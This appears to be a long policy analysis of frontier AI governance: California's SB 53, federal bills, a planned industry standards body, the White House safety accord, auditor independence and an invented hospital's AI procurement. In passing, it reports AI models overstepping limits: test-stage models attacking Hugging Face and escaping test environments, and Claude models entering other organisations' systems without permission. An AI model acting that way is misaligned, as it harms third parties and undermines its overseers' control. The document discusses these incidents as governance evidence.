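The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no SB 53 penalty appears to have become public since. OpenAI may have been right about what it meant, but a promise commits a company to little if the company can wait until after a release to interpret unclear wording in its own favor. The Midas Project fairly replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand. Courts could enforce this, because SB 53 requires them to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A judge could reasonably read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, which would make vagueness riskier.

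SB 53 also limits vagueness by requiring a framework to describe an approach to all ten subjects and making it a violation not to publish a compliant one. A developer that wrote only "we take security seriously" about its model weights would have described no practices. But the law doesn't specify how much detail is enough, so this limit will stay weak until the state or a court does.

There is also little evidence that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer. Companies evidently had motives for promising little before the law gave them another. xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened their wording in the summer and autumn of 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, but gave competition as its reason.

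Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company chooses its own plan, can change it as needed, and must only avoid violating it or lying about it. That is a fair description, but the law is still an improvement on a plan that a company could break without legal consequences.

The best remedy would be to reward developers for making precise commitments. SB 53 already does something similar for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal text at least as strict as the state's reporting rules, and a developer that declares it will follow that text counts as complying with those rules for as long as it does so. If California treated developers that adopted a recognised safety standard the same way, Cedar would gain legal certainty from its specific commitment, much as a company in the EU does by following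 a harmonised standard. The state would first have to find a standard with enough substance, and ISO/IEC 42001 probably isn't one because it lets each company set its own limits.

### Capable models below the computing threshold

SB 53 uses computing power as a rough measure of danger. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a good reason to doubt that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

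If Anthropic counts operations as SB 53 does, those models are not frontier models under the law. The company is probably still a large frontier developer, because "most" suggests that at least one model was above the threshold. But many of the duties apply to particular models. For a model below the threshold, Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report, apply its framework or report incidents. It may do all three voluntarily, and SB 53 encourages developers to report such incidents.

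SB 53's whistleblower provisions are an exception because they refer to "foundation models" of any size, so a safety researcher at a frontier developer could report a danger from a smaller model and still be protected.

The problem will probably get worse. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which a developer uses its computing power three times as efficiently as the year before. At that rate, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train one year would take 5 × 10^25 the next. The later model would be as capable and dangerous as the earlier one, but the law would not cover it.

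The legislature expected the compute threshold to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, though it can't change them itself. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. The current threshold is hard for outsiders to check, since Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

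Lowering the threshold would help for a year or two. A more lasting solution would be to use a threshold only to identify the companies, and apply the duties to every general-purpose model that a large developer releases or uses extensively itself. This would bring in some harmless small models, but a short report on each would take little work.

### "Trust but verify" in California, New York and Illinois

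*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. So the state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better laws.

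The first half of this is convincing for a technology that changes so quickly. SB 53 is much weaker on the second half. An official who reads Cedar's summary of its own risk assessment has confirmed that a summary exists but has not checked whether the classifiers work. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better evaluation methods and fuller information about serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider some basic questions unresolved, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

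One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. All three organizations are involved in the system the report describes. The contributors know the subject well, but the report is not a hostile assessment of "trust but verify".

According to the report, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This may do more for consistency than anything in the law's text. A developer that can satisfy three states with one document has little reason to write three, and it would find it hard to ignore a shared interpretation of how much detail the law requires. But the states might interpret similar words differently or copy California's mistakes. If New York and Illinois also define an incident by deaths and billions of dollars, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported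 in all three states. They could avoid much of this by issuing joint guidance with a single reporting form.

### Three federal bills

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so its future depends partly on Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer newsletter, December 2026) describes three federal proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has passed, and none would override stronger state laws.

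| Proposal | Who would write the standard | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standard, so companies and states would probably keep writing the rules | The new regulator, through evaluations |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | In effect the government, through what it approves | The government, before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Largely the government, which could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

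The FRONTIER Act is the closest to SB 53, but it adds a regulator that could do the checking California lacks. The MONITOR Act goes further, because Cedar could no longer release a model on its own judgement alone. But approval before release might not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, which came from models still in testing. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing it, and the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That bill has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it became law in January 2027.

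## The planned joint standards body and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, and the leading American developers have started on two arrangements that don't need one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body that borrows from the way American stockbrokers regulate themselves. These three companies and three others have also signed a set of safety pledges with the White House.

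### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and punishes violations. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency in charge of financial markets, supervises it.

Lawyers call a body like FINRA a self-regulatory organisation. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has used this model for subjects that were too technical and changed too quickly for federal officials, such as futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Membership is compulsory, the industry funds the organisation, and a government agency can direct or veto its actions.

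Brokers have less freedom than the term "self-regulatory" suggests. FINRA's rules have the force of law, and FINRA can fine or expel member firms and ban brokers. The SEC can cancel or rewrite the rules. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. On FINRA's board, 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to member firms, outnumber 10 governors from the industry.

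FINRA's record is mixed, and *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects the main complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement there, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If compliance would cost a firm $20 million a year, and breaking the rule would bring a $10 million fine every second year, the firm would pay an average of $5 million a year in fines and save $15 million a year by not complying.

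FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities disputes, and it used only public information, so FINRA may have known things SLCG didn't, but zero is still surprisingly low. These complaints show that legal powers and a public majority on the board don't guarantee strict enforcement, though they don't show that investors would be better off without FINRA.

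### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American standards body for frontier AI, based on FINRA. The body would use capability tests to decide which models count as "frontier" and then test those models for dangers, working with government agencies and laboratories where national security was at stake. It would also encourage developers to publish model cards, protect their systems against hackers and pay for safety research.

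Hassabis wanted most of the money to come from industry, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. But he proposed a board that would include independent experts and people from the open-source community.

Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, testing would become mandatory before a model could be distributed in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, describe a review up to 30 days before release, whereas Kahn reports at least 30 days. "Up to" would let a developer give testers only a few days, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2025.

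People who agree on little else supported the idea. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was less satisfied. He understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear plan for making the scheme compulsory.

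Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers a federal agency, which fits his calls for laws on testing and auditing. An agency has legal powers from the start and answers to elected politicians. Thomas gives two reasons for choosing a self-regulatory organisation instead. A good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, and Congress doesn't let civil servants earn that much. The president can also now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a private board may be better protected from political pressure. The second reason seems weaker, because Thomas's design puts a government agency above the board, and a president could interfere through that agency.

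### What a supervised body could do

Thomas describes in more detail than the companies have how a supervised body for AI might work. Suppose Cedar, a large developer, belonged to such a body. Technical staff, some on loan from Cedar and its rivals, would draft a rule that agents under test must have no route to the open internet. Once the board and the supervising agency had approved the rule, it would bind every member.

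The agency could also ask the body for a rule and set a deadline. If the body missed the deadline or produced a weak rule, the agency could impose its own. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because otherwise the members' best strategy would be to write the minimum the law required.

Examiners would be separate from the people who design the tests, and would review training and internal use as well as released models. If an examiner found that Cedar had left a connection open and Cedar disputed the finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a fix. If that failed, Cedar would get a formal hearing and could appeal to the board, then the agency, then a federal court. The body might order extra tests or closer monitoring, while the agency would handle large fines and the suspension of a model already in use.

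Thomas would fund all this with a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Cedar then couldn't threaten to withdraw its contribution in a dispute with an examiner. Nguyen and colleagues, who include a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and a former chief AI adviser at NIST, have a similar aim. They would use multi-year agreements to tie each developer's contribution to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that a developer couldn't quietly withdraw either.

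All of these powers would require legislation. As a temporary substitute, Thomas suggests that the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supplies for national security. The government could then limit its AI purchases to companies that followed the resulting standards.

### The plan loses its supervisor

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the government seemed likely to take part. According to Bloomberg, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-style body under the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Both the government and the AI companies had reason to want a more orderly process. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI.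 Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

The draft executive order then stalled because it failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to a report by The Information cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies decided to go ahead on their own.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The other reported details come from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the body would have no government oversight and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative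 name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies had considered several well-known people to run it. It appears not to have launched by early December.

Later reports, which Stan also relays, list three subjects for its standards: testing models before release, reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Common rules on any of these would be useful. California's incident rules did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but the Standards Authority could ask its members to report every escape from a test environment. If it also required all members to use the same form, researchers could compare Google's incidents with OpenAI's.

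Testing will be harder to standardise. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models soon master the benchmarks, that test results often come without a margin of error, and that a certificate for one version of a model means little after an update. They recommend certifying a company's testing process and its continuous monitoring instead. Such a certificate would probably stay valid for longer, but as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could follow a good process and still accept too much risk. A useful standard would need to set limits on risk as well as requirements for the process.

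A purely private body might also have to leave sensitive tests on cyberattacks and biological weapons to others, or do them with less information. Thomas expects examiners to need security clearances for this work, and the government issues those clearances.

### How it would differ from the Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes research and recommended practices, and its members use it to share information about threats and about weaknesses in their models. It doesn't license models or fine companies that ignore its advice.

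The Standards Authority would add something if it checked whether members followed its standards and told the public when they didn't. Nobody has announced what enforcement powers it would have. If it has none, the three companies will mostly have created a second Forum with fewer members. Even a small power would help. Members could agree in advance to let the authority publicly name any company that misses a reporting deadline. This would not require a law, and a company could no longer wait until after an accident to decide whether to be open about it.

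### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, but Microsoft and Amazon did not.

The text fits on one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies with frontier models should set up:

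- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the faults.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

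The wording on hacking followed a series of accidents. By September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed accidents of their own.

The structure resembles the four risk roles in the EU's Code of Practice, with an outside auditor added. Meta refused to sign the Code, so its signature on the accord is some progress. But the accord gives American officials no power to demand documents from Meta, whereas the EU's AI Office can.

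Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Standards Authority would be an obvious place to do this, although three of the six signatories are not among its founders.

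### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord included no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and has experience supervising FINRA from his time as chair of the SEC.

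On 3 December the task force met the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI. (Musk runs both.) Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| What each company should do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety team to watch over its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
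| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because each company need only "aim" to hold the board meeting by that date, according to the White House statement, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from a Reuters report. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and none of the five commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings.

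The dates are in a slightly odd order, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards to audit. This could be useful if the auditor helps to spot gaps in the drafts. But an auditor who helped write a standard would later be judging its own work, so the company should ask the auditor only for comments and have its own staff write the drafts.

Each company writes its own minimum standards. Suppose Cedar and its smaller rival Elm had both signed. Cedar's standard cuts test agents off from the internet and sets an alarm that stops them within a minute if they find a way out. Elm's standard has an employee read the agents' logs every Friday. Both companies could have a safety team, an auditor, a roadmap and a board committee by the end of January, and both auditors could truthfully report that the controls operate as written. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted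 about two and a half days, so if Elm's agents started a similar attack on a Monday, it would end before anyone read the logs.

The accord therefore does more to align the companies' organisational structures than their safeguards. The companies could improve on this in January by publishing their minimum standards side by side.

There is no penalty for missing a deadline or failing an audit, though other laws might still apply. A company that announced an audit and never hired an auditor could face a claim that it had misled customers or investors. If a company copied its minimum standards into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, the state could seek a fine when the company broke them. The five commitments don't require companies to copy their standards into that framework, but a company could do so within a week to make its pledge more credible.

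This is how FINRA compares with the two American arrangements for AI:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | The authority | Each company, within four agreed layers |
| Who has to follow them | Every member firm; membership is compulsory | Not announced, but presumably only companies that join | The six signatories, as a voluntary pledge |
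| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | Perhaps auditors that the authority certifies | The company's own team, auditor and board committee |
| What the government does | Supervises, and can change the rules | Nothing | Agrees dates with the companies and meets them |
| Penalties | Fines, bans and expulsion | Not announced | None |

### Would the founders write rules that suit themselves?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

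Gomez has an interest in the answer, because Cohere came last when SaferAI scored 12 developers' frameworks and would have a lot of work to do to meet a strict common standard. But he could still be right about the danger. If the Standards Authority required a $10 million test programme for each new model, testing one model would take 0.1% of Cedar's annual revenue of $10 billion, but 3.3% of Elm's $300 million. The founders could write such a rule without bad motives, just by describing what they already do.

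Thomas replies that taking part costs very little compared with the computing for a frontier model. This is a good answer about money, at least for companies that train their own large models. It helps Elm less if a rule assumes a structure that its 60-person company doesn't have, such as four separate risk departments. Someone from a small developer has to be present when the drafters discuss such a rule.

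The usual protection is a board with a public majority. Thomas would also have developers elect the industry governors together, so that no company has its own seat, and would require each new public governor to win majority support from both the public and the industry governors. On a board like FINRA's, that means at least seven of the 12 public governors and six of the 10 from industry. The industry couldn't appoint a sympathetic public governor by itself, but five industry governors could block every candidate they thought too strict, so the rule protects the companies at least as well as it protects the public.

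Nguyen and colleagues warn that even a good board can undergo "composition drift", in which its public governors acquire conflicts of interest and its attention moves away from the public. They would keep industry money out of standard-writing altogether. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, while neutral funders would pay for the work of deciding what "safe" means, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. That is a cleaner separation than FINRA has, but it depends on finding neutral funders who will pay year after year, and Nguyen and colleagues don't name any.

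Thomas's one encouraging point about enforcement is that competitors want to see one another inspected. Every rule is cheaper for some companies to follow than for others, so some company usually gains when the body enforces it. This probably works better in a large group such as FINRA, which has thousands of members. The planned body's three founders, two of which have had models break into other organisations' systems, might prefer not to push for inspections of one another.

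### Open models and foreign developers

A body run by three companies that mainly sell access to their models could easily write rules that don't fit a developer that lets anyone download its models. For example, it might require classifiers to screen every conversation about biology. Cedar can follow that rule, but a developer of an open-weight model can't, because users can remove the classifier. The rule would in effect define the safest model as one like Cedar's.

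It might be true for the most dangerous abilities. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives rough estimates in which the cyber harm from downloadable weights is twice the harm from unfiltered access through a developer's service. But a standards body should hear from the people who disagree before reaching that conclusion.

Hassabis would give the open-source community seats on the board. Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models out of the organisation and have the supervising agency set their rules. Public money would pay for testing the models, and those that passed would go on a register. A company that deployed a registered model would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards. Thomas's approach is workable but needs an agency. Without one, the founders could adopt only Hassabis's approach.

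The accord does slightly better than the Standards Authority here, since Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, signed it. Neither arrangement includes a Chinese developer, and Thomas thinks it would be untenable to let one vote on American rules or see the results of sensitive tests. Yet Kahn describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top American models. A school or bank that found the American rules burdensome could buy a foreign model instead. Thomas wants Congress to stop cloud companies from offering foreign models that haven't met the standard. That would cover most business use, but individuals could still download the models.

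Nguyen and colleagues also expect allied officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept a body that American companies pay for. They propose reserving seats for those officials' governments and for public-interest groups from the start. The founders could do this without legislation, and it would be an easy way to answer some of Gomez's criticism.

### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

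Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed may be lenient. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers that pay for their own evaluation with the companies and banks that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Investors relied on those ratings, many of which turned out to be far too generous.

Few people think financial audits are worthless, even though companies choose their own auditors. Financial auditors work to detailed common standards and can lose their licence, and a regulator inspects those who audit listed companies. But an AI auditor in January 2027 would work from each client's own minimum standards and have no regulator of its own. If it was too lenient, outsiders would probably find out only after an accident.

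There are several ways to make the auditor less dependent, and a company could adopt most of them without waiting for the others:

- The independent board committee, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor and decides whether to keep it.
- The contract runs for a fixed term of several years, so that a critical report doesn't cost the auditor next year's fee.
- The company publishes the auditor's name, what the auditor could examine, and a summary of the findings.
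- A shared body certifies auditors and assigns them to companies, which pay into a common fund.

The last of these would remove most of the conflict of interest, and the Standards Authority may be partly designed for it, since certifying auditors is one of its reported tasks. But the founders would then control the body that certifies their own auditors. A public majority on the certification panel would help, as would a rule that only this panel can withdraw an auditor's certificate.

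An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. Nguyen and colleagues note that evaluators now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. Even a completely independent auditor can report only on what it is shown, which may be a tidy set of documents. The Hugging Face attack came from models in testing, so an auditor needs to see what happens inside the company before release.

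There may also be too few auditors. Six companies have promised to hire one by the end of December, but most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Nguyen and colleagues want to make evaluation a profession, with scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators don't simply move on to jobs at developers. Thomas suggests licences for the safety officers who sign off on tests inside companies. An officer could lose her licence for signing a bad report, and could use it to find work elsewhere if she refused to sign. These proposals will take years to produce many qualified people, and the accord's first deadline is less than a month away.

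### What competition law allows

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rivals may agree among themselves. This is a real constraint on a standards body, because a safety rule can also be a convenient way to share out a market. Consider three agreements that Cedar and Elm might make:

| Agreement | Likely view under competition law |
|---|---|
| Both use the same form to report incidents | Little risk, since they still compete on everything that customers pay for |
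| Neither releases its next model before June | Serious risk, because customers would wait longer for better products |
| Both raise prices by 2% to pay for safety tests | Almost certainly illegal |

The middle case, a joint delay, is the difficult one. It might be best for safety if both companies had found a danger that neither could yet control, but it would also remove each company's fear of losing customers to the other, which competition law is meant to preserve. A standard that bars release until a model passes a test is easier to defend than an agreed date, because a company that passes early can release early.

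American courts have dealt with abuse of a standards process before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving a plastic rival. The plastic conduit lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers from antitrust law, even though they had broken none of the association's rules and many governments had adopted its code as law. Cedar and its allies could face a similar antitrust problem if they voted down a safeguard because it would help open-weight models compete.

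The OECD is fairly relaxed about joint safety work. It advises finding out early what the law requires in each country and avoiding anything that could look like a breach. For the Standards Authority, that would mean keeping prices, customers and launch plans out of its meetings, having a competition lawyer attend, and writing down the safety reason for each rule. It could also show its draft rules to the competition authorities before adopting them. Publishing the drafts would help legally, and it would let Gomez object to specific clauses rather than complain about a cartel.

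Government supervision would have made this easier. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination, and a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could protect developers until then. The three companies are going ahead without government supervision, so they also give up the legal protection that might have come with it. They may therefore stick to uncontroversial subjects such as reporting forms, and avoid agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to release.

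## A hospital buys an AI assistant

Northfield, an invented 300-bed hospital in Ohio, buys an AI assistant that reads a patient's record, writes a half-page summary and suggests a dose for the drug the doctor has chosen. Cedar, a large developer, trained the model, and Rowan, a small vendor, built the assistant around it. Rowan also sells the assistant to a public hospital in Dublin, where the EU AI Act applies.

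Information about the assistant passes from Cedar to Rowan, then to the hospital, then to the doctor, and some of it gets lost at each step.

### From the developer to the vendor

Cedar gives Rowan model documentation, which describes what the model can do, and a usage policy, which limits what Rowan may do with it. The two companies also sign a contract covering price, service and liability.

In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act makes the documentation compulsory. Cedar has to give companies that build on its model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This includes the tasks the model is meant for, the formats it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data, though Cedar can protect its trade secrets. Cedar must also publish a summary of its training content. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) points out that a company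 in Rowan's position can rely on this summary instead of documenting training data it never had. Rowan has to document only what it controls, such as the medical reference texts that its assistant consults.

Suppose Cedar's usage policy allows medical products only if a qualified professional reviews each answer before it affects a patient. Rowan can't supervise doctors in Ohio, so it copies the requirement into its contract with Northfield. Cedar then can't know whether anyone on the ward follows it.

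The contract may give Rowan little protection. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's report on a discussion in Singapore, notes that developers can supply a model "as is", and that customers with few developers to choose from may have to accept the terms or go without. Laws on unfair contract terms limit how much risk a company can avoid this way. Some developers promise to cover claims that their models infringe intellectual property, which would help Rowan if a publisher sued but not if a patient did.

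The most important gap in Cedar's documents is how well the model handles hospital records, which Cedar never studied. Cedar tested the model on medical exam questions, which are typed and complete, whereas hospital records are full of abbreviations, scanned letters and results in different units. Partnership on AI's *AI Safety in Practice*, a summary of an October 2024 workshop, recommends that each company in the chain run tests suited to its own role, and that companies building models into products test again as the models change. Rowan runs its own test on 500 records and finds that the assistant misses 8% of the results that appear only in scanned letters.

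### From the vendor to the hospital

Rowan states in its instructions for use that the assistant is for adult patients, that a doctor must check every dose, and that summaries "may not reflect all scanned documents". Rowan keeps the 8% figure in its files, and Northfield will probably see it only by asking.

Hospitals can find suitable questions in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The council is a coalition of American health organisations and companies that advises the government. Its guide sorts AI tools into four levels of impact and gives automated dosing recommendations as an example of the second-highest. It also offers sample contract terms, which for this purchase would mean:

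- Rowan gives 30 days' notice of planned updates, with notes on any changes to the model.
- Northfield tries each update on a separate test system, and may delay or reject it.
- Rowan helps to restore the previous version if an update makes the assistant worse.
- Rowan discloses which outside models and data sources it uses.
- Rowan reports critical failures within two hours and others within 24, and looks for the root cause.
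- Northfield may audit Rowan on 30 days' notice.

A hospital that obtained all of this would be in a strong position. The sample clause on liability is less helpful. The council warns against inappropriate caps on damages when AI harms a patient, but its sample wording caps the vendor's total liability except for breaches of confidentiality or data security, intellectual property infringement, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. The cap would therefore apply when ordinary carelessness injures a patient. If Northfield copied the clause with a cap of $400,000 and had to pay a patient $3 million because of a careless mistake by Rowan, it could recover at most $400,000, and it or its insurer would have to cover the other $2.6 million. Northfield should add injury to patients to the exceptions, or at least base the cap on the size of a likely claim instead of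 the price of the software.

Rowan might refuse. The council reports that vendors shift risk to health organisations through one-sided terms, and CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, says its members have limited negotiating power with vendors. Rowan might offer an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead, but Northfield would learn nothing about scanned letters from it.

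### From the hospital to the doctor

Northfield condenses the contract and the instructions into one page of staff rules and a half-hour training session. The main rule is to check every suggested dose against the patient's record.

Hardly anyone could follow this rule. A doctor who gets 40 suggestions in a shift and needs five minutes to check each one properly would spend more than three hours checking. In practice she will check only the doses that look odd. Cedar's policy, Rowan's contract and Northfield's rules still require a professional review, and each organisation can believe the review takes place.

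A narrower rule would work better: "If the patient has letters from another hospital, open them before you accept a dose." But Northfield can write that rule only if it knows about the weakness with scanned letters, and Rowan's instructions mention it so vaguely that a busy manager could easily miss it.

Many clinicians don't know what the rules on AI are. Healthcare Dive cites a survey in which more than 80% of American physicians said they use AI professionally, and a separate report in which 27% of clinicians said they knew how their organisations were handling AI governance.

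### What the EU AI Act requires of each party

Rowan's customer in Dublin has legal duties as well as contractual ones. These are the main rules for passing information and responsibility down the chain:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Cedar | Documentation for companies that build on its model | August 2025 |
| 25(4) | Rowan and its suppliers, including Cedar | A written agreement on the information, technical access and help that Rowan needs to comply with the Act | With the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
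| 26 | The hospital | Follow the instructions for use, put trained people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months, and stop and report if the system seems dangerous | The same |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers | Assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use | December 2027 |

Article 27 covers only some high-risk systems. Software that suggests doses probably counts as a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply and the hospital wouldn't need to do the rights assessment. A system that ranks emergency patients by urgency is on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, so a public hospital would have to do the assessment before using it. The distinction is a little odd from a patient's point of view, because an assistant that reads English records better than translated ones could treat people unequally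 in either role.

A hospital can also become the legal provider of a system, with all of a vendor's duties. Under Article 25, this happens if the hospital puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of a lower-risk system so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital could easily do the last of these by accident. Suppose the Dublin hospital also buys Rowan's cheaper product, which only tidies up doctors' notes, and a manager starts using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first. The hospital would now be the provider of a high-risk system. It would need technical documentation, a risk management system and a formal conformity assessment for a model it can't inspect. Rowan would normally have to co-operate and supply information, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system. The hospital's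 staff rules should therefore repeat any such restriction from Rowan's usage policy in plain words.

### The shared guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

Back in Ohio, Northfield has to decide where to get its own rules for AI. It could use shared guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. CHAI (2025) announced the guidance on 17 September 2025.

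*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, has seven elements: governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, and whether they will adjust or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Before signing a contract, the hospital and vendor should discuss who will monitor the tool. The vendor should also have a clear way to tell the hospital about updates, which may call for an unplanned check.

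All of this would help Northfield, but the guidance is deliberately general. CHAI (2026) added detail in May with playbooks covering eight areas, including how to manage outside suppliers. More than 100 health-care organisations took part in the work.

The Joint Commission then launched a voluntary certification in June 2026, after consulting more than 20 groups (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). It assesses how an organisation uses AI and doesn't validate individual products (Fierce Healthcare, *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*). Hospitals can apply even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit them.

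The assessors' method is more thorough than a policy review. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), an executive at the first certified health system says the assessor picked one AI tool from the inventory and asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor contract, the data behind the hospital's evaluation and the risk rating. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used the tool. An assessor who did this at Northfield would probably discover that doctors don't check most doses. But a hospital may have dozens of AI tools, and an assessor learns little about the others by examining one.

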